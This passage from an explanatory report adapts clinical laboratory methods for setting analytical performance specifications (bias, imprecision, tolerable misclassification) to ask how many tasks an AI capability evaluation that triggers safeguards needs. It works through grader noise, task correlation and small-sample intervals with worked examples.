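*CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper about using AI models to grade other models' answers, separates the random components. In simplified form, for n tasks, m answers to each task and K gradings of each answer:

standard error = √( T/n + R/(nm) + G/(nmK) )

T is the variance between tasks, R is the variance between repeated answers to the same task, and G is the variance from grading. More tasks reduce all three terms. More answers per task reduce only the R and G terms, and more gradings reduce only the G term.

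Suppose that grading is perfect and that, for a model with a true score of 60%, T is 0.16 and R is 0.08. These are invented values, but they add up to 0.24, the variance of 0.6 × 0.4 for a single pass-or-fail result. The developer can then compare several plans:

| Plan | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 3.5 |
| 200 tasks, four runs each | 800 | 3.0 |
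| 200 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 2.8 |
| 800 tasks, one run each | 800 | 1.7 |

If the 200 tasks happen to suit the model, they suit it on every run, so rerunning them cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Here, that keeps the standard error from falling below 2.8 points. Like the recalibrated instrument, the evaluation has an error that stays fixed when the developer reruns the same tasks but varies when the developer uses fresh ones. Reruns can also make the score look more precise than it is. Scores from repeated runs of these 200 tasks would scatter by only about 2 points, although the standard error of a single run is 3.5 points.

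Repeated runs are still useful where a model's answers are erratic. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), a single run is most variable on questions the model gets right about half the time. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), asking three models for new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading the same answers. Its developers therefore kept the same panel of AI graders and spent their budget on more answers.

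Grading noise can be larger for a single answer. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used an AI model to grade each participant's work ten times. For 17% of the responses, the highest and lowest grades differed by at least 1.5 points out of 10. The researchers used the average of the ten grades. Averaging works well against this kind of noise, but none of these figures includes error from the choice of tasks. Qiu's results with mathematics templates suggest that this error can be the largest component when tasks resemble one another.

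#### The systematic part

A grader that makes mistakes at random can still shift the average score. If it reverses one verdict in twenty, a model with a true score of 63% loses an average of 3.15 points from correct answers marked wrong and gains 1.85 from wrong answers marked correct. Its average score falls to 61.7% because it has more correct answers than wrong ones.

Using several AI graders reduces only the error caused by differences between them. In the *CyclicJudge* formula for judge bias, the error from picking some graders out of a panel disappears once the developer uses the whole panel. But if every grader on the panel is too lenient, the average will be too. Comparing AI grades with human ones can reveal this bias if the human grades are a good reference. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a student's expected exam mark depended partly on which pair of people graded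 the exam, and some pairs disagreed about four times as much as others.

Suppose that incomplete elicitation lowers the average score by 4 points and nobody notices. A model with a true score of 63% will then average 59%, just under the trigger. The normal approximation gives these chances of a miss:

| Independent tasks | Chance of a miss, no bias | Chance of a miss, bias of −4 points |
|---|---|---|
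| 200 | 19% | 61% |
| 800 | 4% | 72% |
| 3,200 | less than 0.1% | 87% |

With the bias, extra tasks make the decision worse because they bring the score closer to 59%, which is on the wrong side of the trigger. For a model with a true score of 70%, extra tasks would make a miss less likely, because its score would still average 66%. The bias has in effect moved the trigger to a true score of 64%, and extra tasks only make the test apply that unintended trigger more consistently.

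Under the total-error formula, an unbiased evaluation with 200 tasks has a total error of 1.65 × 3.5, or about 5.7 points, when the true score is near 60%. An undetected bias of 4 points raises the total to 9.7. Quadrupling the tasks lowers it only to 6.9, and the developer would need about 2,200 tasks to get back to 5.7. If the total allowable error were 3 points, no number of tasks would be enough, because the bias alone exceeds that limit.

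#### Correcting what can be measured

Metrologists' advice to remove known bias works well for some grading errors. Take the grading program that wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten, and assume it never accepts a wrong one. Without a correction, the test would miss a model with a true score of 63% about 83% of the time. The developer checks the program on 100 answers known to be correct, finds that it accepts 90, and divides the measured score by 0.9. This brings the average back to 63%.

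The correction raises the standard error from 3.5 to about 4.4 points, because dividing by 0.9 enlarges the random error and the acceptance rate, which comes from only 100 answers, is itself uncertain by about 3 points. The chance of a miss still falls from 83% to about 25%, because the score no longer has a large bias.

Incomplete elicitation is harder to correct, since no answer key shows what the model could do at its best. The developer can try to improve the elicitation, but must set aside part of the total allowable error for any shortfall that may remain. In *Response to Wytze P. Oosterhuis*, Mackay and Badrick (2019) likewise argue that bias and drift in laboratory instruments directly reduce the room left for imprecision. If the total allowable error were 5 points and the developer assumed no bias, about 260 independent tasks would be enough at a multiplier of 1.65. With an allowance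 of 2 points for incomplete elicitation, only 3 points would remain for random error, and the evaluation would need about 730 tasks.

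## How does a tolerable rate of wrong decisions become a precision target?

Under model 1b of the Milan consensus, the limit on a test's errors comes from the decisions that depend on the test. Researchers choose how often a measurement error may lead to a wrong decision, then work backwards to the bias and imprecision that would produce that rate.

### From true values to wrong decisions

Researchers have used many techniques for this, but Smith, Shinkins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a framework for outcome-based analytical performance specifications*, found the same three steps behind the 82 studies they reviewed:

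1. Give each patient a true value, either by taking real test results as the truth or by drawing values from a plausible distribution.
2. Add bias and random error to get a measured value.
3. Work out the consequences of the difference. In most studies this means counting the patients whose true and measured values fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

For the second step, many researchers use an error model such as

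measured value = true value + (true value × CV × random draw) + bias

The random draw comes from a standard bell curve. Suppose a patient's true value is 100, the test has a CV of 5% and a bias of +2, and the computer draws −1.2. The measured value is 100 − 6 + 2, or 96. If the cut-off is 98, the test misses this patient. The computer repeats the process for perhaps 10,000 patients, and then for every combination of bias and imprecision that the researchers want to compare. Smith and colleagues credit James Boyd and David Bruns with first writing such a model as a formula, in a 2001 study.

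The three steps give a misclassification rate for each combination of bias and imprecision. To get a performance specification, researchers then set the highest rate they will tolerate and find the combinations that stay below it.

Smith and colleagues demonstrate this with a hypothetical test. Healthy people average 30 units with a standard deviation of 5, while ill people average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The test must miss fewer than 10% of ill people (a sensitivity above 90%) and raise false alarms for fewer than 20% of healthy people (a specificity above 80%). These limits allow a coefficient of variation (CV) of up to 20% if the test has no bias, or a bias between −8 and +6 units if it has no imprecision.

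These limits imply a cut-off of about 40 units, so we can check the 20% by hand. Without measurement error, the cut-off is two standard deviations below the ill people's average, and the test detects about 98% of them. A CV of 20% adds scatter of about 12 units to their results, which raises the standard deviation from 10 to √(10² + 12²), or 15.6. The cut-off is then only 1.28 standard deviations below the average, and sensitivity falls to 90%.

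The same calculation shows that the two limits can't be used together, so the specification is a set of acceptable combinations of bias and CV. A bias of −4 units, for example, is well within the permitted range but allows a CV of only about 12%.

### A limit from a single distance

A short formula can replace the simulated population when the decision depends on one well-defined difference. *Establishing Pragmatic Analytical Performance Specifications for Blood Beta-Hydroxybutyrate Testing* (Kilpatrick, Butler and colleagues, 2023) uses such a formula for a test that helps doctors recognise and treat diabetic ketoacidosis. In this emergency, a shortage of insulin lets acids called ketones, mainly beta-hydroxybutyrate, build up in the blood.

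Guidelines divide blood ketone concentration into four categories: below 0.6 mmol/L (normal), 0.6 to 1.5, 1.6 to 2.9, and 3 or more (probable ketoacidosis). Kilpatrick and colleagues accepted that a result might put a patient one category too high or too low, because most such patients would still get further attention. An error of two categories could lead to completely wrong treatment, so a patient at 3.0 mmol/L should almost never get a result of 1.5 or lower, an error of at least 1.5 mmol/L.

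For an unbiased test, the chance of an error that large is Φ(−distance / standard deviation), the same rule that gives the chance of a wrong classification near a threshold. Solved for the standard deviation, it becomes

largest tolerable standard deviation = distance / z

where z is 2.33 for an error rate of 1%, 1.64 for 5% and 1.28 for 10%. At 1%, the limit is 1.5 ÷ 2.33, or about 0.64 mmol/L, which is 21.5% of 3.0.

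During treatment, doctors want the concentration to fall by at least 0.5 mmol/L an hour. They compare two results, and each has its own random error, so the difference between them scatters √2 times as much as a single result. Kilpatrick and colleagues required only that a measured fall of 0.5 should reflect a real fall of some size:

largest tolerable standard deviation = 0.5 / (√2 × z)

At an error rate of 5%, this gives 0.215 mmol/L. Meters round their results to one decimal place, which uses up a little of the allowance and leaves 0.211, or 7.0% of 3.0. The full set of limits on the CV is:

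| Probability of a right conclusion | Avoiding a two-category error at 3 mmol/L | Confirming a fall from 3 mmol/L | Confirming a fall from 6 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39.0% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 30.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 21.5% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

At the same probability and concentration, confirming a fall takes more than four times the precision needed for diagnosis. A constant bias, by contrast, cancels out when doctors compare two results from the same meter, but it reduces the distance between diagnostic categories. A bias of 0.8 mmol/L shrinks that distance from 1.5 to 0.7 mmol/L and lowers the CV limit for diagnosis at 99% from 21.5% to 10%.

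At the highest concentration tested in an earlier evaluation, three of the four existing meters had a standard deviation above the 95% limit for confirming a fall. The sickest patients have the highest concentrations, although doctors also follow their blood acidity, glucose and symptoms.

The treatment formula gives the chance that a patient whose level has not changed will appear to improve by 0.5 or more. To turn this into 95% confidence that a patient is improving, we must assume that rises and falls of every size were equally likely beforehand. If the treatment usually works, a measured fall of that size justifies more than 95% confidence.

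### Why HbA1c has so many limits

The limits for HbA1c, which range from 2% to 9%, come from papers that Loh and colleagues reviewed in 2021. Eight of the 18 papers used model 1b. Of those eight, five were simulations, two were statistical derivations and one was a survey of doctors. Three of the eight gave no numerical limit, and the whole range comes from the other five.

This range partly reflects different views about how large a change in a result matters. The most frequently cited limit, 2%, is based on expert opinion and treatment trials suggesting that a change of 5 mmol/mol is clinically significant. A laboratory with a CV of 2% can detect such a change with 95% probability. The 9% limit comes from the survey, in which general practitioners in six countries said how much a result would have to change before they altered a patient's treatment. Many wanted to see a larger change, which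 a less precise test could detect. The practitioners also tolerated much less error when a patient's HbA1c was rising than when it was falling.

The choice of probability had an even larger effect. Lowering it from 95% to 80% raised the limit from 9% to 25% with the same survey answers.

The acceptable imprecision also depends on what the test is for. In 2023 Rotgers and colleagues allowed a CV of 4.3% for diagnosis but only 2.4% for monitoring, for results in mmol/mol. In the older percentage units, the corresponding limits are 2.6% and 1.6%, because the two scales have different zero points and the same error is a smaller share of the result. Published limits can therefore be compared directly only when they apply to the same units.

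With so many candidates, a specification can depend on which study is chosen. The 3.00% limit for HbA1c in the list of desirable measurement uncertainties is based on a paper by Nielsen and colleagues, who calculated that this much uncertainty would misclassify 2% of people when doctors diagnose diabetes. The list's minimum standard is an uncertainty of 3.7%, which would misclassify 3.7% of people. The calculation links each precision to an error rate, but it does not establish that 2% is a good target or that 3.7% is tolerable. Other models also give different error rates for the same precision.

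### Counting doses and costs

A misclassification rate gives trivial and dangerous mistakes equal weight. Some researchers have therefore examined how errors affect the treatment a patient would receive or the money a health service would spend.

#### Insulin doses

Intensive-care staff and people with diabetes use glucose meters to choose insulin doses. If a meter reads too high, the patient may get too much insulin and develop dangerously low blood sugar. Boyd and Bruns (2001) simulated true glucose values, added meter error, and compared the doses that a dosing schedule prescribed for the true and measured values. For the two doses to match 95% of the time, the meter's bias and coefficient of variation both had to be below 1% or 2%, depending on the schedule and the patient's glucose level.

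Many of the wrong doses were only one step away from the right one on the schedule. Karon, Boyd and Klee (2010) studied larger errors in intensive-care patients under tight glucose control. Their simulation, as Horvath, Bossuyt and colleagues describe it in *Setting analytical performance specifications based on outcome studies*, compared three levels of total error. At 20%, some dosing errors were large enough to cause hypoglycaemia. At 15% such errors were very infrequent, and at 10% the meter was safe to use. With no bias, a total error of 15% allows a CV of nearly 8%. So a meter could be several times less precise if the aim was to prevent dangerous doses rather than to get every dose exactly right.

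An older tool, the error grid, builds this judgement into a chart. In 1987 Clarke and colleagues plotted meter readings against laboratory results and divided the chart into five zones by the harm the resulting insulin dose might do. Zone A contained clinically accurate readings, and zone E contained errors that would lead to a dangerous failure to treat. The zones depended on the opinions of a small group of experts, and later researchers consulted larger groups.

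#### The price of a calcium bias

In a 2004 study for NIST, *The Impact of Calibration Error in Medical Decision Making*, Gallaher, Mobley and colleagues measured the consequences of calibration error in dollars. High blood calcium can be a sign of cancer or of overactive parathyroid glands, and its symptoms are vague, so doctors depend on the laboratory to detect it. Interviews with laboratory managers and manufacturers suggested that faulty calibration could bias results by 0.1 to 0.5 mg/dL, while the normal range is only 8.9 to 10.1 mg/dL.

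Gallaher and colleagues examined which tests and procedures about 89,000 Mayo Clinic patients had in the year after a first calcium result, rather than assuming that doctors act at a sharp cut-off. The number that doctors ordered rose gradually with calcium. For example, there were about 0.02 parathyroid hormone tests per patient when the first result was within the normal range, 0.28 at 10.4 mg/dL and 0.58 at 11.0. The researchers then added up the costs of 26 procedures associated with high calcium to plot follow-up cost against the first result. An upward bias in the calcium measurement moves every patient to a more expensive point on that curve.

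On average, a bias of 0.1 mg/dL added about $17 per patient, and a bias of 0.5 mg/dL added $56. The researchers then supposed that faulty calibration material from one manufacturer affected 15% of tests for a year, or about 3.55 million patients. The extra cost would be between $60 million and $199 million.

These figures are probably too high, because the curve shows what doctors did for patients with a given result, and many of those patients were actually ill. One of the 26 procedures was parathyroid surgery, which a healthy person with a slightly inflated calcium result would seldom undergo. Gallaher and colleagues tried to exclude unrelated care by counting no procedure more than three times per patient, but this limit does not separate the effect of the result from the effect of the disease.

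The study also leaves out imprecision. *Analytic Performance Goals Based on Direct Effect of Analytic Bias on Medical Classification Decisions* (Klee, 1995) supports its focus on bias, finding that changes in bias have the dominant effect on how a test classifies patients. The study does not set a limit, although a buyer could compare the costs it estimates with the price of better calibration. The largest bias in the study is half the total error of 1.0 mg/dL that, according to Westgard, US regulators allowed when they checked laboratories' calcium results.

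### Who decides how many errors are tolerable?

Each of these calculations depends on a judgement that cannot be derived mathematically. One way to get it is to ask the people who make the decision. Than and colleagues (2013) asked emergency clinicians in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand what risk of a heart attack or other major cardiac event within 30 days would be acceptable for patients who arrive with chest pain and go home after assessment. Of the 1,029 who answered, 55% accepted a risk of 0.5% or more, including 40% who accepted 1% or more, and the other 45% wanted a risk below 0.5%.

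The researchers concluded that clinicians might expect a diagnostic strategy to have a sensitivity of at least 99%. But a 1% risk among patients sent home differs from missing 1% of the patients who will have a cardiac event, and converting one to the other depends on how common such events are. Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci (2019) report in *Time to Move On* that as few as 10% of emergency patients with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have an event, and that the strategy correctly clears 60% of the other 900, sending 540 of them home. To keep the risk among everyone sent home at 1%, the strategy can miss about five of the 100, so a sensitivity of about 95% is enough. If 280 of the 1,000 will have an event, it can miss only about four and needs a sensitivity of about 98%.

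Stated preferences can also be stricter than practice. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score for effectively and safely discharging patients with low-risk chest pain* reports that 2.2% of the 926 patients whom doctors sent home had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 28.2% of the whole group studied. The 2.2% rate was above the 1% that most clinicians in the survey said they would not accept, though none of the 926 died.

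For new tests, regulators and health services sometimes write the requirement down in advance as a target product profile. The British medicines regulator did this for rapid COVID-19 tests after consulting manufacturers, health professionals and other regulators. It set an acceptable sensitivity of 80% and a desirable sensitivity of 95%. For specificity, the acceptable level was 95% and the desirable level was 99%. A profile gives developers a clear target, but its figures still come from expert opinion and are often round numbers such as 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%.

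Patients may judge differently from doctors. Skeie, Thue and Sandberg (2001), in *Patient-derived Quality Specifications for Instruments Used in Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose*, asked 201 people with type 1 diabetes which changes in their glucose they considered significant and used their answers to set specifications for home meters.

Lord and colleagues (2019) proposed a more systematic method, which makes the trade-off between misses and false alarms explicit. Their guide uses net benefit, a measure from decision analysis. Experts first state how many false alarms they would accept in order to detect one more case. Then

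net benefit = cases detected − (false alarms / acceptable false alarms per case)

Suppose that the experts would accept nine false alarms per detected case and that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. An existing test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity detects 90 cases and raises 180 false alarms, so its net benefit is 90 − 180/9, or 70. A new test with 90% specificity would raise 90 false alarms, so it would need a sensitivity of at least 80% to match that net benefit. Researchers can then use the error model to find how much bias and imprecision the new test can have while still meeting the minimum sensitivity and specificity.

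This method still requires a value judgement, because someone has to choose the figure of nine, and a hospital with few beds may choose differently from one with many. But experts can discuss how many unnecessary treatments are worth one detected case more easily than whether a CV should be 3% or 4%.

### What could make the limits wrong?

A more basic doubt is whether precision affects patients the way the models assume. No direct trial has settled this. Horvath and colleagues explain that such a trial would need very many patients, because the expected benefit is small, and that the technology might be out of date before the trial ended.

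People who take the blood thinner warfarin need regular tests of how quickly their blood clots. In related trials, according to Horvath and colleagues, patients who tested themselves with portable devices and managed their own treatment had fewer blood clots and deaths than those under standard monitoring, with no increase in harm from bleeding. Specialists had expected more dosing mistakes because the devices are less precise and less accurate than laboratory tests, and a model that compared single results would also have favoured the laboratory tests. The patients probably did better because they tested more often and adjusted their doses more closely.

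The evidence for glucose meters is more reassuring. The simulations in *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* predicted more severe hypoglycaemia when meters had large random errors or consistently read high. An earlier study of patient records had linked meters that read high to more hypoglycaemic comas, which supports the direction of the predicted effect. However, the simulated patients were modelled on only 55 people observed for a month.

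#### Different patients, different limits

A limit derived in one population may not suit another. If only 20 of 1,000 patients are ill instead of 100, the existing test in the net-benefit example detects 18 cases and raises 196 false alarms. Its net benefit is then 18 − 196/9, or about −4, which is worse than testing nobody. Sensitivity and specificity can also change. A test will detect a larger share of cases in a clinic that sees mostly severe ones than in a general practice where many patients are only slightly over the cut-off.

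The *APS calculator*, a simulation tool that Çubukçu and colleagues published in 2024, sets limits on measurement uncertainty from specific clinical requirements and population data. A laboratory can therefore use data from its own patients instead of borrowing a limit from another country. In 2025 Çubukçu described computer simulation as a complementary tool for setting specifications. That seems right, because a simulation can show how a limit changes with the population and the tolerated error rate, but the user has to supply both.

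Researchers often treat ordinary test results as the true values, even though those results already contain measurement error. Only a handful of the studies in Smith and colleagues' review tried to remove it. If the trials that established the cut-off used a test with an upward bias, the cut-off also includes that bias, and a perfectly accurate test would classify patients differently from the trials.

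#### Doctors know more than the test result

Most simulations assume that a doctor acts on one number. Real doctors also consider symptoms, history and other tests, and they give a borderline result less weight than a very abnormal one. In the chest-pain study, doctors evidently noticed something that the HEART score left out. The score combines a patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. Of 524 patients with a low score, doctors sent 401 home and kept 123. Only 0.2% of those sent home were having a heart attack at that first visit, compared with 4.9% of those kept.

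A simulation that leaves out such knowledge will usually exaggerate the harm from an imprecise test and may produce too strict a limit. One remedy is to study what doctors actually do, as Gallaher and colleagues did with calcium. Hyohdoh and colleagues (2021) did this on a larger scale, with 65 million test results from 99,000 patients. They looked for the values at which doctors ordered another test or started a drug, and used these to estimate "real-world clinical decision intervals". Such data replace guesses about doctors' behaviour, but they can also include bad habits. If doctors overreact to small changes, a limit based on their behaviour will reflect that overreaction.

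#### Which outcomes should count?

Specialists have also disagreed about what an outcome is, with some counting the test result itself and others the treatment that follows. *Frameworks of health outcomes for performance specifications in laboratory medicine* (Bossuyt et al., 2026) compares seven general frameworks. Most distinguish physical, mental and social health and focus on how well a person functions in daily life. Bossuyt acknowledges that, by that standard, most model 1b studies have measured only proxies, such as a correct diagnosis.

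A proxy is reasonable where good evidence connects it to health. A missed heart attack clearly matters, while the benefit of detecting a very mild case of disease may be uncertain. The frameworks give researchers a common list of outcomes to look for, but they don't specify an acceptable error rate.

That choice remains central even for specialists who want to put model 1b into routine use. *Moving to practice with the application of Milan model 1b-based analytical performance specifications* (Panteghini, 2025) lists three things experts must settle for each test: the acceptable misclassification rate, the patients and setting, and the intended use. For now, a published limit is best read as conditional on the acceptable error rate. A meter with a CV of 7% is precise enough to confirm a fall in ketones from 3 mmol/L if a 5% error rate is acceptable, but not if only 1% is.

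## How precise must a capability evaluation be when its score triggers safeguards?

AI evaluation has no counterpart to the Milan consensus, so applying that consensus's three models to a capability score is a proposal, not established practice. The tolerable error rates in the running example are also hypothetical. With those rates, the outcome model requires a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, which takes about 200 independent tasks to achieve. The models based on variation and on the state of the art give much weaker guidance.

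### Choosing the tolerable errors

A direct study under model 1a would compare the harm that follows when developers rely on more precise and less precise evaluations. No such evidence exists, and it would be hard to collect because few AI models are capable enough to matter, severe harm is rare, and any two models differ in far more than the precision of their tests. The indirect approach, model 1b, is also harder to justify for AI than for medicine. Panteghini and colleagues would do without direct studies only if the consequences of right and wrong classification are known, and for AI they mostly aren't.

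The indirect route requires choosing tolerable rates of misses and false alarms, and the smallest difference that matters. Suppose the developer in the running example, whose threshold is 60%, decides that an error of 5 points or more is serious. It will accept a 5% chance of missing a model with a true score of 65%, and a 10% chance of a false alarm for a model with a true score of 55%. It tolerates more frequent mistakes for models between those two scores.

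The lower rate for misses reflects the view that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, which already has some support in AI research. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues this for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do harmful things. It recommends planning a study around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, with at least 95% power and a 5% significance level. At 95% power, a study would miss a real effect of that size 5% of the time.

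The 5-point distance is harder to defend, because a point doesn't mean the same thing on every test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single answer to each question. When they had to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A developer would have to set the distance separately for each evaluation, ideally using evidence about what people can do with a model at each score.

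### Calculating the number of tasks

Call the number of tasks n. A model with a true score of 65% has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / n), or 0.477/√n. In a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors below the centre. To keep misses at 5%, the trigger can be no higher than

0.65 − 1.645 × 0.477/√n = 0.65 − 0.785/√n

For a model at 55%, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / n), or 0.4975/√n, and 10% of results lie more than 1.282 standard errors above the centre. To keep false alarms at 10%, the trigger can be no lower than

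0.55 + 1.282 × 0.4975/√n = 0.55 + 0.638/√n

With few tasks, the lowest permitted trigger is above the highest permitted one, so no trigger works. The smallest adequate evaluation is the one in which the two limits meet:

0.65 − 0.785/√n = 0.55 + 0.638/√n

Rearranging gives 1.423/√n = 0.10, so √n is 14.23 and n is about 203. Putting this value of n back into either limit gives a trigger of 59.5%. The trigger is slightly below the threshold because the developer tolerates fewer misses than false alarms.

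In general, if H is the higher true score and L the lower one,

n = [ ( z₁√(H(1 − H)) + z₂√(L(1 − L)) ) / (H − L) ]²

where z₁ belongs to the tolerable rate of misses and z₂ to the tolerable rate of false alarms. With 203 tasks, the standard error at a true score of 60% is 3.4 points. That is the performance specification for this decision, provided that the score has no bias.

The number of passes must be a whole number, which slightly changes the result. With 200 tasks and a trigger at 119 passes, the exact probabilities are about 4.5% for a miss and 11% for a false alarm. A test with 206 tasks and a trigger at 123 passes meets both limits.

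Other choices lead to very different requirements:

| Tolerable misses | Tolerable false alarms | Independent tasks | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at 65% | 10% at 55% | 203 | 59.5% |
| 5% at 65% | 5% at 55% | 257 | 60.1% |
| 1% at 65% | 10% at 55% | 306 | 58.6% |
| 20% at 65% | 5% at 55% | 149 | 61.7% |
| 5% at 70% | 10% at 50% | 49 | 59.2% |
| 5% at 62.5% | 10% at 57.5% | 818 | 59.7% |

Cutting misses from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more tasks, while halving the smallest difference that matters takes four times as many. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for any score with an upper and a lower limit. Apart from a small logarithmic term, the number of test items grows with the inverse square of the tolerable error. The smallest difference that matters, which is the developer's least certain choice, therefore has the largest effect on the number of tasks needed.

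The fourth row uses 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the convention in much of experimental science. It needs the fewest tasks of the four plans with 5-point distances, but it misses one in five models at 65% and about two in three exactly at the threshold. The convention suits a researcher who wants to avoid announcing an effect that isn't there. It is a poor default for safeguards, where missing a capable model is the more dangerous mistake.

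Miller used the same convention in 2024 when he introduced many AI researchers to this kind of planning. In his example, which compared two models on the same questions, detecting a 3-point difference took 969 questions, and he suggested that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. That is about five times as many independent tasks as the hypothetical developer needs. If the smallest difference that mattered were 2 points instead of 5, however, the developer would need about 1,280.

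Official guidance now recommends this kind of planning too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to use power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of items. It doesn't say which error rates to use, and interpreting results is outside its scope.

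The same document says evaluators should work on elicitation with different items from those in the final score, which increases the number of tasks a developer needs. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. A developer with 200 tasks would then have 40 to 60 for the final score, and at 50 tasks the standard error is 6.9 points, twice the specification. If the final score used 25% of the tasks, the developer would need about 810 in total to keep 203 for it. The network calls these shares a rule of thumb, and a developer with a large collection could use a smaller share for tuning.

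### When tasks resemble each other

All these numbers hold only if the tasks are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 tasks come in 40 groups of five, such as five questions about the same laboratory procedure, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. A correlation of 0 would mean that the results are unrelated, and 1 would mean that the model always passes or fails all five tasks together.

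Let m be the size of a group, ρ the correlation and v the variance of a single result. If the results were independent, their sum would have a variance of mv. With correlation, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρv. The total is

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 tasks carry as much information as about 91 independent ones (200/2.2). The standard error at 60% rises from 3.5 to 5.1 points. With the trigger still at 59.5%, the chance of a miss at 65% is about 14%, and the chance of a false alarm at 55% is about 19%.

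To meet the specification again, the developer needs 203 × 2.2, or about 450 tasks, in 90 groups. Adding more tasks to the existing 40 groups would never be enough, because a group of any size carries no more information than 1/ρ independent tasks. That limit is 3.3 here, so 40 groups are equivalent to at most 133 independent tasks. To match 203, the developer would need at least 61 groups.

Real correlations vary widely. Qiu found a typical value of 0.74 among mathematics problems generated from the same template, but only 0.037 among programming tasks from the same software repository in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs. If 200 tasks came in groups of five, they would provide as much information as about 51 independent tasks at the first correlation and 174 at the second. A developer therefore has to estimate the correlation from data instead of using the hypothetical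 0.3.

Results from earlier models can supply that estimate without extra testing. Qiu used the results of ten randomly chosen systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the scores of 119 others would scatter if 40 tasks came from only a few repositories. For tests drawing on two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the typical result, and predictions from three earlier systems were nearly as accurate as those from ten. Individual systems differed more from the prediction, because the correlation depends on the model as well as the test. The simple design effect also needed an adjustment when a test used a large share of the available groups. Without the adjustment, it underestimated the growth in scatter on the mathematics problems by 13–21%.

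Ignoring groups of related questions makes a result look much more precise than it is. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the score for the whole pool of problems only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates from the finished test, a method closely related to the clustered standard errors that Miller recommended, raised this to 85%. Widening the ordinary intervals using a correlation estimated from separate pilot data raised it to about 93%. A test with few groups contains too little information to estimate how much groups differ, so that estimate has to come from other data.

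### When there are few tasks

With few tasks, a bell curve approximates the distribution of scores poorly, partly because scores move in large steps (5 points at a time with 20 tasks) and the distribution is lopsided when the true score is near 0% or 100%. The usual confidence interval also takes its standard error from the measured score, so it is too narrow when that score is near 0% or 100%.

Suppose that a model passes all 20 tasks in a small test. Four methods give these 95% intervals for its true score:

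| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 83.2% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all true scores equally likely beforehand | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The exact method rules out every true score p that would make such a high result too unlikely. The chance of 20 passes in a row is p²⁰, which falls below 2.5% when p is less than 83.2%. Wilson's method also uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate true score instead of the measured one. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each true score was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all scores as equally likely, s passes and f failures give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f.

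For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over exact intervals, which are usually wider than necessary. When tasks come in groups, they recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups. In their simulations of small grouped tests, only this model produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should.

A better interval describes the uncertainty accurately but does not reduce it. If a test has 20 tasks and 12 passes trigger safeguards, the binomial distribution gives a 24% chance of missing a model whose true pass rate is 65% and a 41% chance of a false alarm for one whose true pass rate is 55%. A developer with a small test should plan from the start with this distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of passes.

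Exact methods matter most when the threshold is close to zero, as it might be for a task so dangerous that even occasional success is alarming. If a model has a success rate of p, it will fail all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one success triggers the safeguards, a developer needs 59 tasks to have at most a 5% chance of missing a model that succeeds 5% of the time. For a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, the developer needs about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to eight public sets of prompts that test whether models produce harmful outputs. Seven were large enough to detect a 1% rate with 95% probability, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, was too small to detect a 0.1% rate with the same probability.

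### When an AI model grades the answers

Imperfect grading uses up part of the error budget even after a correction, because the developer has to estimate how often the grader is wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that accounts for this uncertainty. People grade a small set of answers to measure the AI grader's reliability, and the AI grader scores a much larger set. The test assumes that a model's failure rate is unacceptable and certifies the model only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. This applies the strict limit on errors to the more dangerous mistake, which is certifying a model whose failure rate is unacceptable.

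In the running example, suppose that the AI grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A model exactly at the 60% threshold would then have an average graded score of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%, or 56%. If the two acceptance rates come from 60 correct and 40 wrong answers that people have checked, the standard error of the comparison with 56% is

√( 0.56 × 0.44/200 + 0.6² × 0.9 × 0.1/60 + 0.4² × 0.05 × 0.95/40 )

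The first term comes from the 200 tasks and the other two from the uncertain acceptance rates. The result is 4.4 points of graded score. One point of true score changes the graded score by 0.85 points, so 4.4 points of graded score correspond to 5.2 points of true score.

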